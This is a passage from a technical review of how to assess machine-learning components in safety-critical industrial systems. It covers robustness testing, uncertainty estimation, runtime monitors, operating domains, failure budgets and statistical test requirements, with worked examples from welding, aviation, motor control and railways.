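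The programme's uncertainty library connects uncertainty with monitoring more directly. It works on forecasting and other numerical predictions, and has three functions. The first attaches error margins to forecasts, and the second uses those margins to score anomalies. For example, a temperature 5 degrees from the forecast is suspicious if the margin is 1 degree, but not if it is 10. IRT SystemX describes both functions as mature, though it has tried the anomaly scores only on synthetic and private data. The third function uses epistemic uncertainty to estimate, during operation, how reliable the model is on each input. It matters most for runtime monitoring but is still exploratory, with encouraging results on some industrial datasets.

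A trial at the industrial gas company Air Liquide illustrates why assessments should cover the whole component. Rain, snow and darkness caused errors in the company's automated bottle inventory. Without changing the counting model, engineers used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the images and turn night scenes into day scenes, and precision rose above 98%. An assessment of the counting model alone would have shown no change. With this pre-processing in place, the monitor should receive the original images as well as the cleaned ones, because the cleaned images don't show how much snow the originals contained.

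Renault's weld inspection was the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. The partners used the tools to evaluate robustness, explainability and monitoring, but IRT SystemX does not mention uncertainty in that trial. All of these results come from the programme's own announcement, which gives no error rates for the welds and no comparison with a team that worked without the method. The evidence supports the claim that large companies can use the method on real problems, but does not establish that their components became safer.

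### Measuring uncertainty inside every stress test

Confiance.ai suits organisations that are able to change how they do engineering. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lighter scheme for models that process industrial time series, such as readings from pressure and temperature sensors. The card is a short document with five parts (general information, intended use, data, evaluation and limitations) and a protocol for producing the evidence in it.

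The protocol starts with engineers counting missing values, checking whether the readings drift over time, and splitting the data chronologically so that all training data predates the test data. They define the operating domain by setting an acceptable range for each sensor or by estimating where the training data becomes sparse. Next they compile a catalogue of stress scenarios, preferably taken from real batches or machines, and otherwise created by adding simulated sensor faults. They measure how unusual each scenario is by its statistical distance from the training data.

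Engineers next combine the three kinds of evidence by computing every performance and uncertainty measure on the ordinary test data and again in each scenario. For forecasts, the uncertainty measures include the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals and the intervals' average width. Suppose that intervals meant to hold 90% of true values do so on ordinary data but hold only 60% when a sensor drifts. Neither a calibration report on ordinary data nor a robustness report that recorded only the average error would show this drop. Finally, the engineers trace the scenarios where the component performs worst back to conditions in the operating domain, and use them to decide what to fix, what to monitor and which risks to accept.

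The example is a "soft sensor" for penicillin fermentation, which estimates the penicillin concentration from other measurements because laboratory tests are slow and expensive. Windmann and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on data from a simulated industrial fermentation to forecast the next 30 time steps from a window of 90. The stress scenarios include sensor noise, missing channels and injected faults. Windmann and colleagues present the results in interactive plots but draw no conclusion about how well the model performed. The example therefore shows that a team can fill in the card and automate most of it, but gives no evidence that the card catches dangerous models. Most of the effort, they report, went into structuring the data and scenarios beforehand. The completed card lists gaps, including long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults and disturbances in the feed.

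Two design choices limit the card's use in critical systems. It documents the model rather than the integrated system, which is the opposite of RUM's approach. Its monitoring consists mainly of checking for drift, and it has no field for what the system does after an alarm. Windmann and colleagues state that the card is not sufficient on its own for high-risk systems. They also deliberately leave out adversarial attacks because these often reveal little about which real disturbances a model can tolerate. This omission is reasonable for a sealed fermenter but not for a camera in a public place.

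### Letting robustness results define the monitor's task

The clearest example of one result serving as input to the next is *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the chipmaker Infineon. The paper presents a life cycle that merges three road-vehicle safety standards, and works through part of it on an electric motor. The motor's controller needs the rotor's angle, which a neural network estimates from the motor's currents and voltages to save the cost of a physical sensor.

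The engineers started with the motor. They decided that its speed could deviate by 2% and that a deviation could last no longer than 10 milliseconds, then simulated how errors in the angle affect the speed. They then set a tolerance of ±3° for the network. They describe this as conservative, although the range of constant errors they report as acceptable, −10° to −5°, is entirely negative.

Next they defined robustness as a probability. For every disturbance *m* in the set *D* that the network has to withstand:

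Pr( |angle with *m* − angle without *m*| ≤ 3° ) ≥ 0.95

The sizes of some disturbances came from the data sheets of typical current sensors, such as a gain error that multiplies the input by between 0.95 and 1.05. The sizes of others, such as missing readings, were assumed. In the tests, more than 95% of estimates stayed within 3° under gain errors, random noise, missing readings, frozen readings and brief spikes. A constant offset in the input, which the paper calls bias, could push the network's estimates outside the tolerance.

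The passes for missing readings, frozen readings and spikes are weaker than they look, because the engineers disturbed only about 1% of the test data. Over 95% of estimates could have stayed within 3° even if the network had failed on every disturbed sample. A fair test would count only the disturbed samples and those just after them.

The robustness results then determine when the monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, should raise an alarm. It should do so for disturbances that make the network fail, but not for those the network can handle, because unnecessary alarms reduce availability. The engineers compared four detectors, and none met this target for every disturbance. For bias, the best was a histogram-based detector, which flags inputs whose values were rare in training. It flagged about 3% of samples with no bias and about 65% at the highest level of bias, where it should have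 flagged all of them. Under changes in motor load, the same detector flagged up to about 90% of samples at levels the network could handle.

The detectors could perform worse in operation, because the engineers tuned each one's alarm threshold separately for each disturbance. In real use nobody knows which disturbance is present, so one threshold has to cover them all. The paper also lists gain errors both among the disturbances that a detector should ignore and among those it should flag. The histogram detector's alarm rate of about 83% at the highest level is a serious fault if the network tolerates gain errors, but fairly good if it does not. A team that copies this scheme should establish which disturbances its network tolerates before it compares detectors.

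Scholz and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection may not be enough, and recommend adding system-level plausibility checks for errors such as bias and gain. They also checked the errors introduced when software converts the network to lower-precision arithmetic so that it can run on the motor's chip, a step that is easy to overlook in an assessment. The engineers allowed 1° for all conversion errors together, equivalent to about 0.017 in the network's outputs, and more than 95% of the measured errors were within 0.005.

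The paper describes uncertainty quantification as a complement to out-of-distribution detection but does not implement it. The demonstration therefore combines two of the three kinds of evidence, on a single test motor.

### Statistical tests for an outside auditor

The other schemes mainly guide the people who build a component. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) sets out a catalogue that auditors at the certification company TÜV Austria use to judge a finished system. The catalogue covers secure software and ethics, and has 13 sections of functional requirements, from task definition to failure handling and documentation.

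For an audit, the developer must define the application domain, including a procedure for drawing test samples from it, and derive minimum performance requirements from a risk assessment. The developer must then use a statistical test on independent samples to show that the system meets those requirements.

The sampling procedure changes what the result means. Suppose a system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contained equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy would require at least 60% on the red parts. Similarly, a weld-inspection component that works on sharp images but fails on rare blurred ones could still have high accuracy on a random sample.

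The statistical test limits the chance that a system passes by luck on a small sample. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy. A system that gets 94 of 100 samples right does not pass at the usual 5% level, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well about 12% of the time. With 188 of 200 right, which is the same accuracy, that chance falls to about 3% and the system passes. If a developer tests three requirements independently at 5% each, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 14%, so the catalogue limits the error rate across all the tests.

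The catalogue applies this approach to monitors. Developers must describe the kinds of abnormal input they expect, collect test data for each, set the alarm threshold on one dataset and measure detection on another. For uncertainty, they must justify their choice of method, test it empirically and say how the system uses the estimates, for example by switching to a fallback when uncertainty is high. They must also identify plausible attack routes and test the model with current attack algorithms. Each mechanism has its own requirements, linked by the shared domain definition. Scholz and colleagues turn the robustness results into a target for the monitor, but the white paper does not describe such a step.

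TÜV Austria's auditors have used the catalogue on several systems in production, so it has had more field use than the card or the motor-control scheme. The white paper lists the common mistakes they found. Some developers simulated difficult operating conditions with image filters and never collected real examples. Some used explanations of a model's decisions to indicate how far to trust them, where they needed uncertainty estimates. Others kept no log of when the fallback took over, or never tested their input checks in isolation. That last finding qualifies RUM's claim of indivisibility, since engineers need to test the parts as well as the whole.

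A certificate from this scheme confirms that a system met the catalogue's requirements. The scheme is not accredited and does not replace the assessments that European law requires for some high-risk systems.

### Matching the scheme to the job

| Scheme | Starting point | Product | How it connects the three | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUM | The whole component | Separate metrics and AI Blueprints | Treats the component as one unit over its lifetime | Announcement only |
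| Confiance.ai | An industrial function | Process models and tools | Uses uncertainty in anomaly scores; per-output reliability is exploratory | Company trials, reported by the programme |
| Robustness card | A time-series model | A completed card | Repeats uncertainty measures in every stress scenario | One simulated fermentation |
| Fraunhofer IKS | The system's tolerance for error | Robustness limits and a target for the monitor | Derives the monitor's task from robustness results; no uncertainty method implemented | One test motor |
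| TÜV Austria | Domain definition and minimum requirements | A conformity statement | Shares one domain definition; tests each mechanism separately | Several audits of production systems |

RUM is currently more useful as a principle than as a procedure. A small team with a forecasting model and modest risks should start with the card, since it takes the least work and its code is public. If engineers can state an embedded controller's permissible error in degrees or volts, the Fraunhofer IKS sequence is the best model to follow, provided the team adds an uncertainty estimate. Confiance.ai suits a company that expects to build many machine-learning components and wants its departments to work the same way. A buyer, insurer or regulator will get the most from the TÜV Austria catalogue, because it specifies how to reproduce a performance claim.

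Teams can also combine RUM with its alternatives. For Renault's weld component, the engineers could run every test on the complete software package, as in RUM. They would then follow the motor-control sequence by deciding how many defects the component may miss and blurring the images in steps to find the level at which it exceeds that limit. The monitor would have to reject images blurred beyond that level and accept most of those below it. The engineers would also recompute calibration at each step, as the card requires.

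The auditors' statistics would still limit what the team can claim. The competition's 500 defective welds are too few to support a strong claim even if all of them are used for testing, and the team needs many of them for training. Blurring the same welds again produces more images without adding new defects.

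## Setting the operating domain and the failure budget

Before these tests can start, engineers need to state the conditions in which the component must work and the rate of dangerous failures the surrounding system can tolerate. They need to specify both together because a component's failure rate changes with the conditions. If a weld-inspection component misses more defects on blurred images than on sharp ones, its overall miss rate depends on how often vibration on the line blurs the images.

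### From operating conditions to measurable inputs

A component can't handle every real-world condition, so setting its operating domain means choosing the conditions in which to use it. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines the operating domain for a system that helps an aircraft land by finding the runway in camera images. It starts with the geometry of the landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the runway's centreline. Further ranges limit its yaw, pitch and roll.

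The network receives pixels rather than angles, so engineers have to translate these limits into properties of the image. They can calculate where the runway could appear in the image from the aircraft's position, its attitude and the camera's focal length. Weather is harder to translate. Engineers have to turn a requirement to work in mist into ranges of contrast and brightness, and justify that those ranges represent mist. They also need to know how often each value occurs, which may differ between Toulouse and Montreal.

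The translation can also change the original domain. An object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so Cappi and colleagues allowed only positions within the approach area of a single runway and required the whole runway to be visible. Such restrictions limit what the aircraft can do, so engineers have to take them back to the designers of the whole system.

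Existing data may not fit the operating domain once it is defined. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (about 64%) in the training set for this task were inside the domain. Training on the other images may do no harm, but error rates and calibration figures that include them do not measure performance under the conditions in the requirements.

Translating the operating domain into limits on the model's inputs is easier in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) because the inputs are already physical measurements. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so a network estimates takeoff weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and simple rules mark an estimate as invalid if any parameter is outside its limits.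 Engineers may narrow the limits where they have little data or the model performs badly. Narrowing the domain lowers the error rate inside it, but the rules then reject more estimates, so the helicopter relies on a fallback more often.

A separate range for each parameter does not fully describe a domain. For example, a range that includes temperatures up to 35°C and another that includes snowfall would allow snow at 35°C. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) distinguishes the list of parameters and ranges from the relations between them. It describes some of those relations, such as ones that depend on weather, as almost impossible to define beforehand. Practitioners also have difficulty with vaguer requirements. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues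 (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical ML systems. One was required to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

Even a simple numerical limit can cause trouble if teams use different values for it. Renault's domain, described earlier, allows a seam to be rotated by 10 degrees either way. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, gives the limit for the same use case as 30 degrees. If testers used 10 degrees and the monitor's developers used 30, the component would accept images rotated further than any it had been tested on.

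The first version of Renault's operating domain is provisional because it still lacks a limit on blur. Engineers can't set that limit until robustness tests show how much blur the component tolerates.

### Dividing the tolerable failure rate

The failure budget starts with the harm that the whole system could cause. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reproduces a simple justification for aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If ten systems each have ten ways to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 possible causes. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of about one in 10⁹ hours (10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

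Less severe failures get larger budgets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are already looking for such signs, so failure of the warning counts as minor and has a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis divided this limit among the system's parts and allowed the ML component to miss a sign in 1 in 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴).

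Conventional practice does not set a numerical failure rate for software. Software does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so engineers look for mistakes in it and control the development process instead. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues made the same point about ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which gives failure rates for hardware but not for software. Pai argues that a trained network can have a failure probability even though it is deterministic, because its inputs vary. The probability is the total frequency of all the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer:

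P(model errs) = Σₓ P(*x*) · [1 if the answer to *x* is wrong, otherwise 0]

The operating domain therefore needs frequencies as well as limits. Pai also proposes counting errors caused by disturbed inputs in the same budget as all other errors. A separate robustness score would leave those errors out of the failure rate.

With a monitor, there are two routes to a dangerous outcome. The model can make an error that the monitor accepts, or the monitor can raise an alarm and the fallback can then fail. The two routes exclude each other because the monitor either accepts an output or rejects it, so their probabilities add up:

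P(dangerous outcome) = P(model errs) × P(monitor misses | model errs) + P(alarm) × P(fallback fails | alarm)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first product is the undetected failure rate. The second includes false alarms, because they also trigger the fallback. The formula counts every error as dangerous, so for Renault "error" would mean a defective weld labelled OK.

As an invented example, suppose a system can tolerate 10 dangerous outcomes in 100,000 outputs, and its engineers allow 8 for undetected errors and 2 for fallback failures. If the model errs on 1% of outputs, the monitor may miss at most 0.8% of those errors. If the monitor raises an alarm on 4% of outputs, the fallback may fail at most once in 2,000 alarms. A team that cannot build such a monitor has to improve the model, narrow the domain or change the system so that it tolerates more errors.

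Repeated observations can relax the requirement on the model. In Pai's example, the component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The component thus seems able to meet its much stricter requirement with a network that detects the sign in 90% of images.

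However, as Pai acknowledges, consecutive images of the same sign are not independent. If the network missed every image of one sign in ten and detected every image of the rest, it would still miss 10% of images, but the component would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai therefore uses independence only to set the requirements, and verification has to use real image sequences.

### Why average rates mislead

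The same problem arises between the model and the monitor. The following figures are invented to show its size.

| Condition | Share of operation | Model errs | Monitor misses an error | Undetected errors, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20% | 8% | 40% | 0.64% |
| No fog | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Simple average or total | 100% | 2% | 12% | 0.66% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2% × 12% = 0.24%. The true rate of undetected errors is 0.66%, almost three times as high, because in fog the model errs more often and the monitor misses more of the errors. The 12% weights each condition by its share of the operation, but it should weight each by its share of the errors, most of which happen in fog. The monitor misses 33% of all errors (0.66% / 2%), and multiplying this by 2% gives the true rate.

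Testing the model and the monitor together avoids this mistake, but engineers should also report the result for each condition. An overall figure holds only while fog makes up 20% of operation, and would be too low for a foggier airport.

The table also shows that excluding fog from the operating domain would cut undetected errors from 0.66% to 0.02% if a perfect fog check switched all foggy operation to the fallback. But if the fallback fails once in every 100 uses, the total rate of dangerous outcomes, ignoring false alarms, would fall only from about 0.67% to 0.22%, and the fallback would cause about nine-tenths of those that remain. Engineers who narrow a domain therefore need to recalculate the whole budget.

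### When one channel might be perfect

Multiplication is valid in one special case, which Littlewood and Rushby analysed. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and is required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

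Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let *p*_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, and this fact says nothing about whether A will fail on a particular demand. For given values of the two probabilities, therefore:

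P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

This step is not valid for two ordinary channels, because some demands are difficult for both. Their joint failure rate is the product of their individual rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. In the fog example, the covariance is 0.42%, the difference between the joint rate of 0.66% and the product of 0.24%.

Even the special case must allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistake in the requirements. If *C* is the probability of such a cause, the bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*_A and 10⁻² for *p*_B, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but *C* would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵. A camera shared by an ML component and its monitor sets a similar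 limit.

The argument extends to a complex channel with a simple monitor, but a learned monitor can't realistically fill the simple channel's role. A single missed error in testing proves that a monitor is imperfect, which makes *p*_B equal to 1, so the bound gives the monitor no credit. The best detector in the motor-control demonstration described earlier missed about a third of the samples with the most bias. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider a perfect model unlikely for any real application because failures are too easy to find. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, later extended the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a monitor that regularly misses errors would not qualify as one either.

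A simple rule can qualify, but only for the property it checks. Engineers might prove that a brightness check rejects every image outside its limits, but the model can still err on well-lit images. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 incident in which a monitor on an Airbus A300 worked as designed and made an emergency worse. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

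How reliably a property indicates danger varies between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby say assessors should measure that reliability rather than claim the property is perfect. A proof can show that a rule's software is correct, but assessors still need tests to measure how often the model's errors get past the rule.

### A guarantee in two levels

Since a learned monitor cannot be perfect, Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee for the model and monitor together. Their monitor records the network's internal features on labelled data, groups similar cases and draws a box around each group. Positive boxes contain cases the network got right, and negative boxes contain cases it got wrong. In operation, the monitor accepts an output if the network's features fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one.

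One level of the guarantee concerns the monitor's confidence on an input that falls in a particular box *b*:

P(error rate in *b* ≤ *ε*_b) > 1 − *δ*_b

*ε*_b is the largest error rate that the guarantee allows, and *δ*_b is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. For example, *ε*_b = 0.01 and *δ*_b = 0.05 mean that, with 95% confidence, the monitor is wrong on at most 1% of inputs in the box.

The other level concerns how often the monitor can judge a future input confidently at all. It limits the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs in one of the confirmed boxes:

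P(error rate of the monitor's box assignment ≤ *ε*_M) > 1 − *δ*_M

Both levels are necessary because a monitor with a few very reliable boxes would satisfy the first but might reject almost every input. The second level shows how much of the operation the boxes cover.

Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving a combined guarantee to future work. One difficulty is that the chances of error add up. If a monitor has 100 boxes and each guarantee has 99% confidence, the chances of error sum to 100%, which gives no assurance that all the guarantees hold together. To have 99% confidence in all of them by this method, each would need 99.99%, and therefore more data. The guarantees also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so they would not hold after a shift such as unfamiliar fog.

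According to the paper, the system's safety argument can use one overall error rate for the model if the model's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures are related, as when fog affects both a camera and a laser scanner, the argument should use a guarantee for each input.

### Deriving a requirement for the uncertainty estimate

A failure budget can also determine how good the uncertainty estimate has to be. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, start with a requirement on the whole system, that the probability of a cost above some limit *c* must be less than *α*. The cost might measure how close a car comes to other vehicles. They then split this probability by situation, *z*, and by the combination of uncertainty and error in the module's output, *l*:

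Σ_z Σ_l P(cost > *c* | *l*, *z*) × P(*l* | *z*) × P(*z*) < *α*

Engineers estimate P(*z*), the frequency of each situation, from representative data. They estimate the first factor by feeding different combinations of error and uncertainty to the rest of the system and recording how often the cost exceeds the limit. The inequality then sets a requirement on the remaining factor, P(*l* | *z*), which is how often the module produces each combination in situation *z*.

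Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the system may exceed the cost limit 1% of the time. It does so after 50% of confident errors, 5% of errors with high stated uncertainty and 0.1% of correct outputs. If 4% of outputs are errors with high stated uncertainty, then at most about 1.4% can be confident errors. This bound is more useful to a developer than a general demand for good calibration, because it limits the mistakes that the rest of the system handles badly.

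The calibration requirement therefore depends on how the system uses the estimate. Deglurkar and colleagues tested this on a Boeing system that checks a runway for vehicles before landing. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to decide whether the object exists. A simple tracker that used only the latest score performed badly when the detector was miscalibrated. Two other trackers, which used the average and variation of recent scores, were much less sensitive to miscalibration, so they could meet the same system requirement with a less well calibrated detector.

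Deglurkar and colleagues compared system designs that use uncertainty with designs that ignore it. They measured each design's ordinary performance and its robustness, defined as the share of tested disturbances under which the average cost stayed below a limit. For the runway system, the disturbance was a change in image brightness. The uncertainty-aware tracker with the lowest miss rate missed 20.4% of objects, compared with 21.7% for the tracker that ignored uncertainty, but its false positive rate was higher, at 7.9% compared with 4.8%. It was also less robust. Its miss rate stayed within the limit for 82% of the brightness range, compared with 93% for the other tracker, and its false positive rate stayed within the limit for only 17%, compared with 80%.

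A second test, on driving software, also had mixed results. One design that kept further from other vehicles when uncertainty was high improved both safety and robustness, but doubled the penalty for driving quality as a whole. Another design, which prioritised staying in lane, tolerated every tested disturbance on the overall measure but was much worse on safety. Adding an uncertainty estimate therefore does not guarantee a safer system, and engineers should make the comparison for their own design. The method is limited for critical use because its robustness measure uses average penalties, which can hide rare disasters, and because it assumes that the system's decisions do not affect its later inputs.

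### How many tests a failure rate needs

Every probability in the budget eventually needs evidence. If a component's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, so:

*n* ≈ ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

Showing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the lower rate to about 4.7 million. Renault would need 3 million defective welds to show a miss rate of 1 in a million. Since about 1.4% of welds are defective, the line would have to produce more than 200 million welds to supply them.

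Railway standards set tolerable hazard rates per hour for four safety integrity levels. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these rates with typical accuracy targets for AI models, which range from 80% to 99%. The formula above gives the testing times below.

| Safety integrity level | Hazard rate must be below | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
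| 2 | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

Running many units in parallel can shorten the calendar time, but not enough for the higher levels. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand, which takes 30,000 tests. Each kind of test case must occur as often as it does in real operation, and testers need a reliable way to tell whether each answer is right.

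The tests must also be independent. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to measure the sign detector's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, but 26,393 consecutive video frames would contain far less information. Showing directly that the component misses at most 1 sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 separate encounters with signs and no misses.

Random tests may also miss a rare but dangerous condition. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore makes coverage of all essential scenarios the first requirement for test cases. Engineers need both kinds of test but should not pool the results, because deliberately adding rare cases changes the measured failure rate.

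Dividing the failure budget between model and monitor does not avoid the need for large numbers of tests. For example, a failure rate of one in a million could come from a model that errs once in 1,000 outputs and a monitor that misses one error in 1,000. Showing the model's rate takes only about 3,000 tests, but showing the monitor's rate takes about 3,000 model errors, all of which the monitor must catch. The model would need about 3 million inputs to make that many errors. Combining the two results also lowers confidence, so if each rate is shown with 95% confidence, their product is supported with only 90%.

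Engineers can collect errors faster by provoking them, for example by blurring images until the model fails. The monitor's miss rate on these errors is valid evidence for the failure budget only if they are as hard to detect as the errors that occur in operation.

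## Measuring robustness and carrying it into the uncertainty estimate

Provoking errors by disturbing images is also the usual way to measure robustness. The earlier test, which blurs weld images in increasing steps, is a disturbance sweep. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe the Confiance.ai programme's process for such sweeps. It starts from a requirement that limits how far the model's behaviour may deviate at a given intensity of disturbance. For Renault, such a requirement might allow the miss rate for defects to rise by half a percentage point at a blur level of 700.

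### Disturbance sweeps

The engineer first chooses a tool that suits the task, the data and the disturbance. The tool disturbs the test set, runs the model on it and compares the model's performance with its performance on the undisturbed data. If the difference is within the limit, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly over, the engineer lowers the intensity of the disturbance until the model passes. If it is far over, the evaluation stops. Awadid and Robert also describe a full sweep, which keeps lowering the intensity until it is close to zero, whatever the result.

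The full sweep is the better choice for a critical system because the monitor's developers need the whole curve. A model that passes only at a lower intensity has still failed the original requirement, so someone has to write the lower limit into the operating domain.

Some of the tools imitate particular camera faults. AIMOS, the CEA-List software, can add blur to represent vibration or poor focus, add noise to represent electrical interference, and remove pixels, lines or columns to represent a failing sensor. Confiance.ai's partners have used the process on weld inspection, but the results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

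In December 2025 the international standards body ISO (2025) circulated a draft standard for statistical robustness tests, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. Under the draft, an organisation defines the operating domain and the disturbances, and sets and justifies its pass mark, before the assessment. Testers then measure each disturbance separately where they can, test meaningful combinations, and judge each part of the domain against its own threshold. Testing only meaningful combinations limits the number of tests, because five kinds of disturbance at five levels each need 25 separate tests, but there are 3,125 ways to combine all five.

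The draft offers two main ways to decide whether a system passes. One compares performance with and without the disturbance. The other counts the test cases in which the system responds wrongly to the disturbance, for instance by changing its predicted label, and often doesn't require knowing the correct labels. The two can give different results. If blur makes a component miss five defects it would otherwise catch and catch five it would otherwise miss, its performance does not drop, but ten of its outputs change.

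ISO's draft suggests treating low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on a few labels, as a sign of robustness. This suggestion needs caution because networks can be confidently wrong, as shown earlier. Entropy may also be low on disturbed images that the model misclassifies.

### Three kinds of certificate

A sweep can find failures but can't rule them out, because it tries only some of the possible disturbances. A certificate covers every disturbance up to a stated size, and engineers have three main ways to obtain one.

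The first is formal verification, in which a solver calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over a region of inputs. If the bounds show that one label always keeps the highest score, no disturbance within the region can change the label. Exact bounds often take too much computation, so practical solvers use looser ones and may fail to certify a robust network. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the computation required grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, that the bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and that they could not apply verification to networks for ImageNet. The solver also needs access to the network's internals and must support its architecture.

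Randomized smoothing needs no such access. The component makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and records the share *p* that gives a particular answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *σ*, then for any other input within distance *r* the share is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ* )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. If 90% of noisy copies give the answer "sound", with *σ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, at least 78% would do so for any image within that distance. The majority answer therefore cannot change.

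The guarantee applies to the component with noise added and does not cover the original network running alone. Engineers can only estimate *p*, so they need many runs per image and a margin for sampling error. Adding more noise makes the guarantee weaken more slowly with distance, but it also hides detail and worsens results for small disturbances.

The remaining method limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving its input by a distance *d* never changes its output by more than *L* × *d*. Finding the exact constant of an ordinary deep network is computationally intractable, and the available estimates are usually far too high. Engineers can instead build the network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1. If every label's score has a constant of 1, a disturbance of size *ε* moves each score by at most *ε*,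 so the leading label stays first if it leads by more than 2*ε*.

This check takes almost no computation in operation, but the special layers lengthen training. In a test by Massena and colleagues on a small network, they added 10% to 20% to the training time. The constraint also tends to reduce accuracy. One of their networks for CIFAR-10 classified 72.6% of validation images correctly, while a large pretrained network in a smoothing study discussed below reached 97.9%. The second network is much bigger, so the constraint explains only part of the gap. The method also does not suit networks with standard attention layers, which include most transformers, because these layers have no overall Lipschitz constant.

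All three kinds of certificate usually measure a disturbance by a simple distance between images, and the certified distances are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves it by about 1.5 in straight-line distance. The studies below certify distances between 0.02 and 1. Certificates are therefore evidence about small changes that an attacker might choose, and engineers still need sweeps for vibration and weather.

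### Split conformal prediction

A certificate limits how far a score can move, but an uncertainty estimate also needs a rule for deciding which scores are acceptable. Conformal prediction provides one. It returns a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, 1 − *α*, so *α* is the share of misses that the engineers accept. The split version works on any trained model:

1. Choose a nonconformity score *s*(*x*, *y*), which is high when label *y* fits input *x* badly. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for *y*.
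2. Take *n* labelled calibration examples that the model has not trained on, and compute the score of the true label for each.
3. Sort these scores and use the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest as the threshold *q*. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For each new input, return every label whose score is at most *q*.

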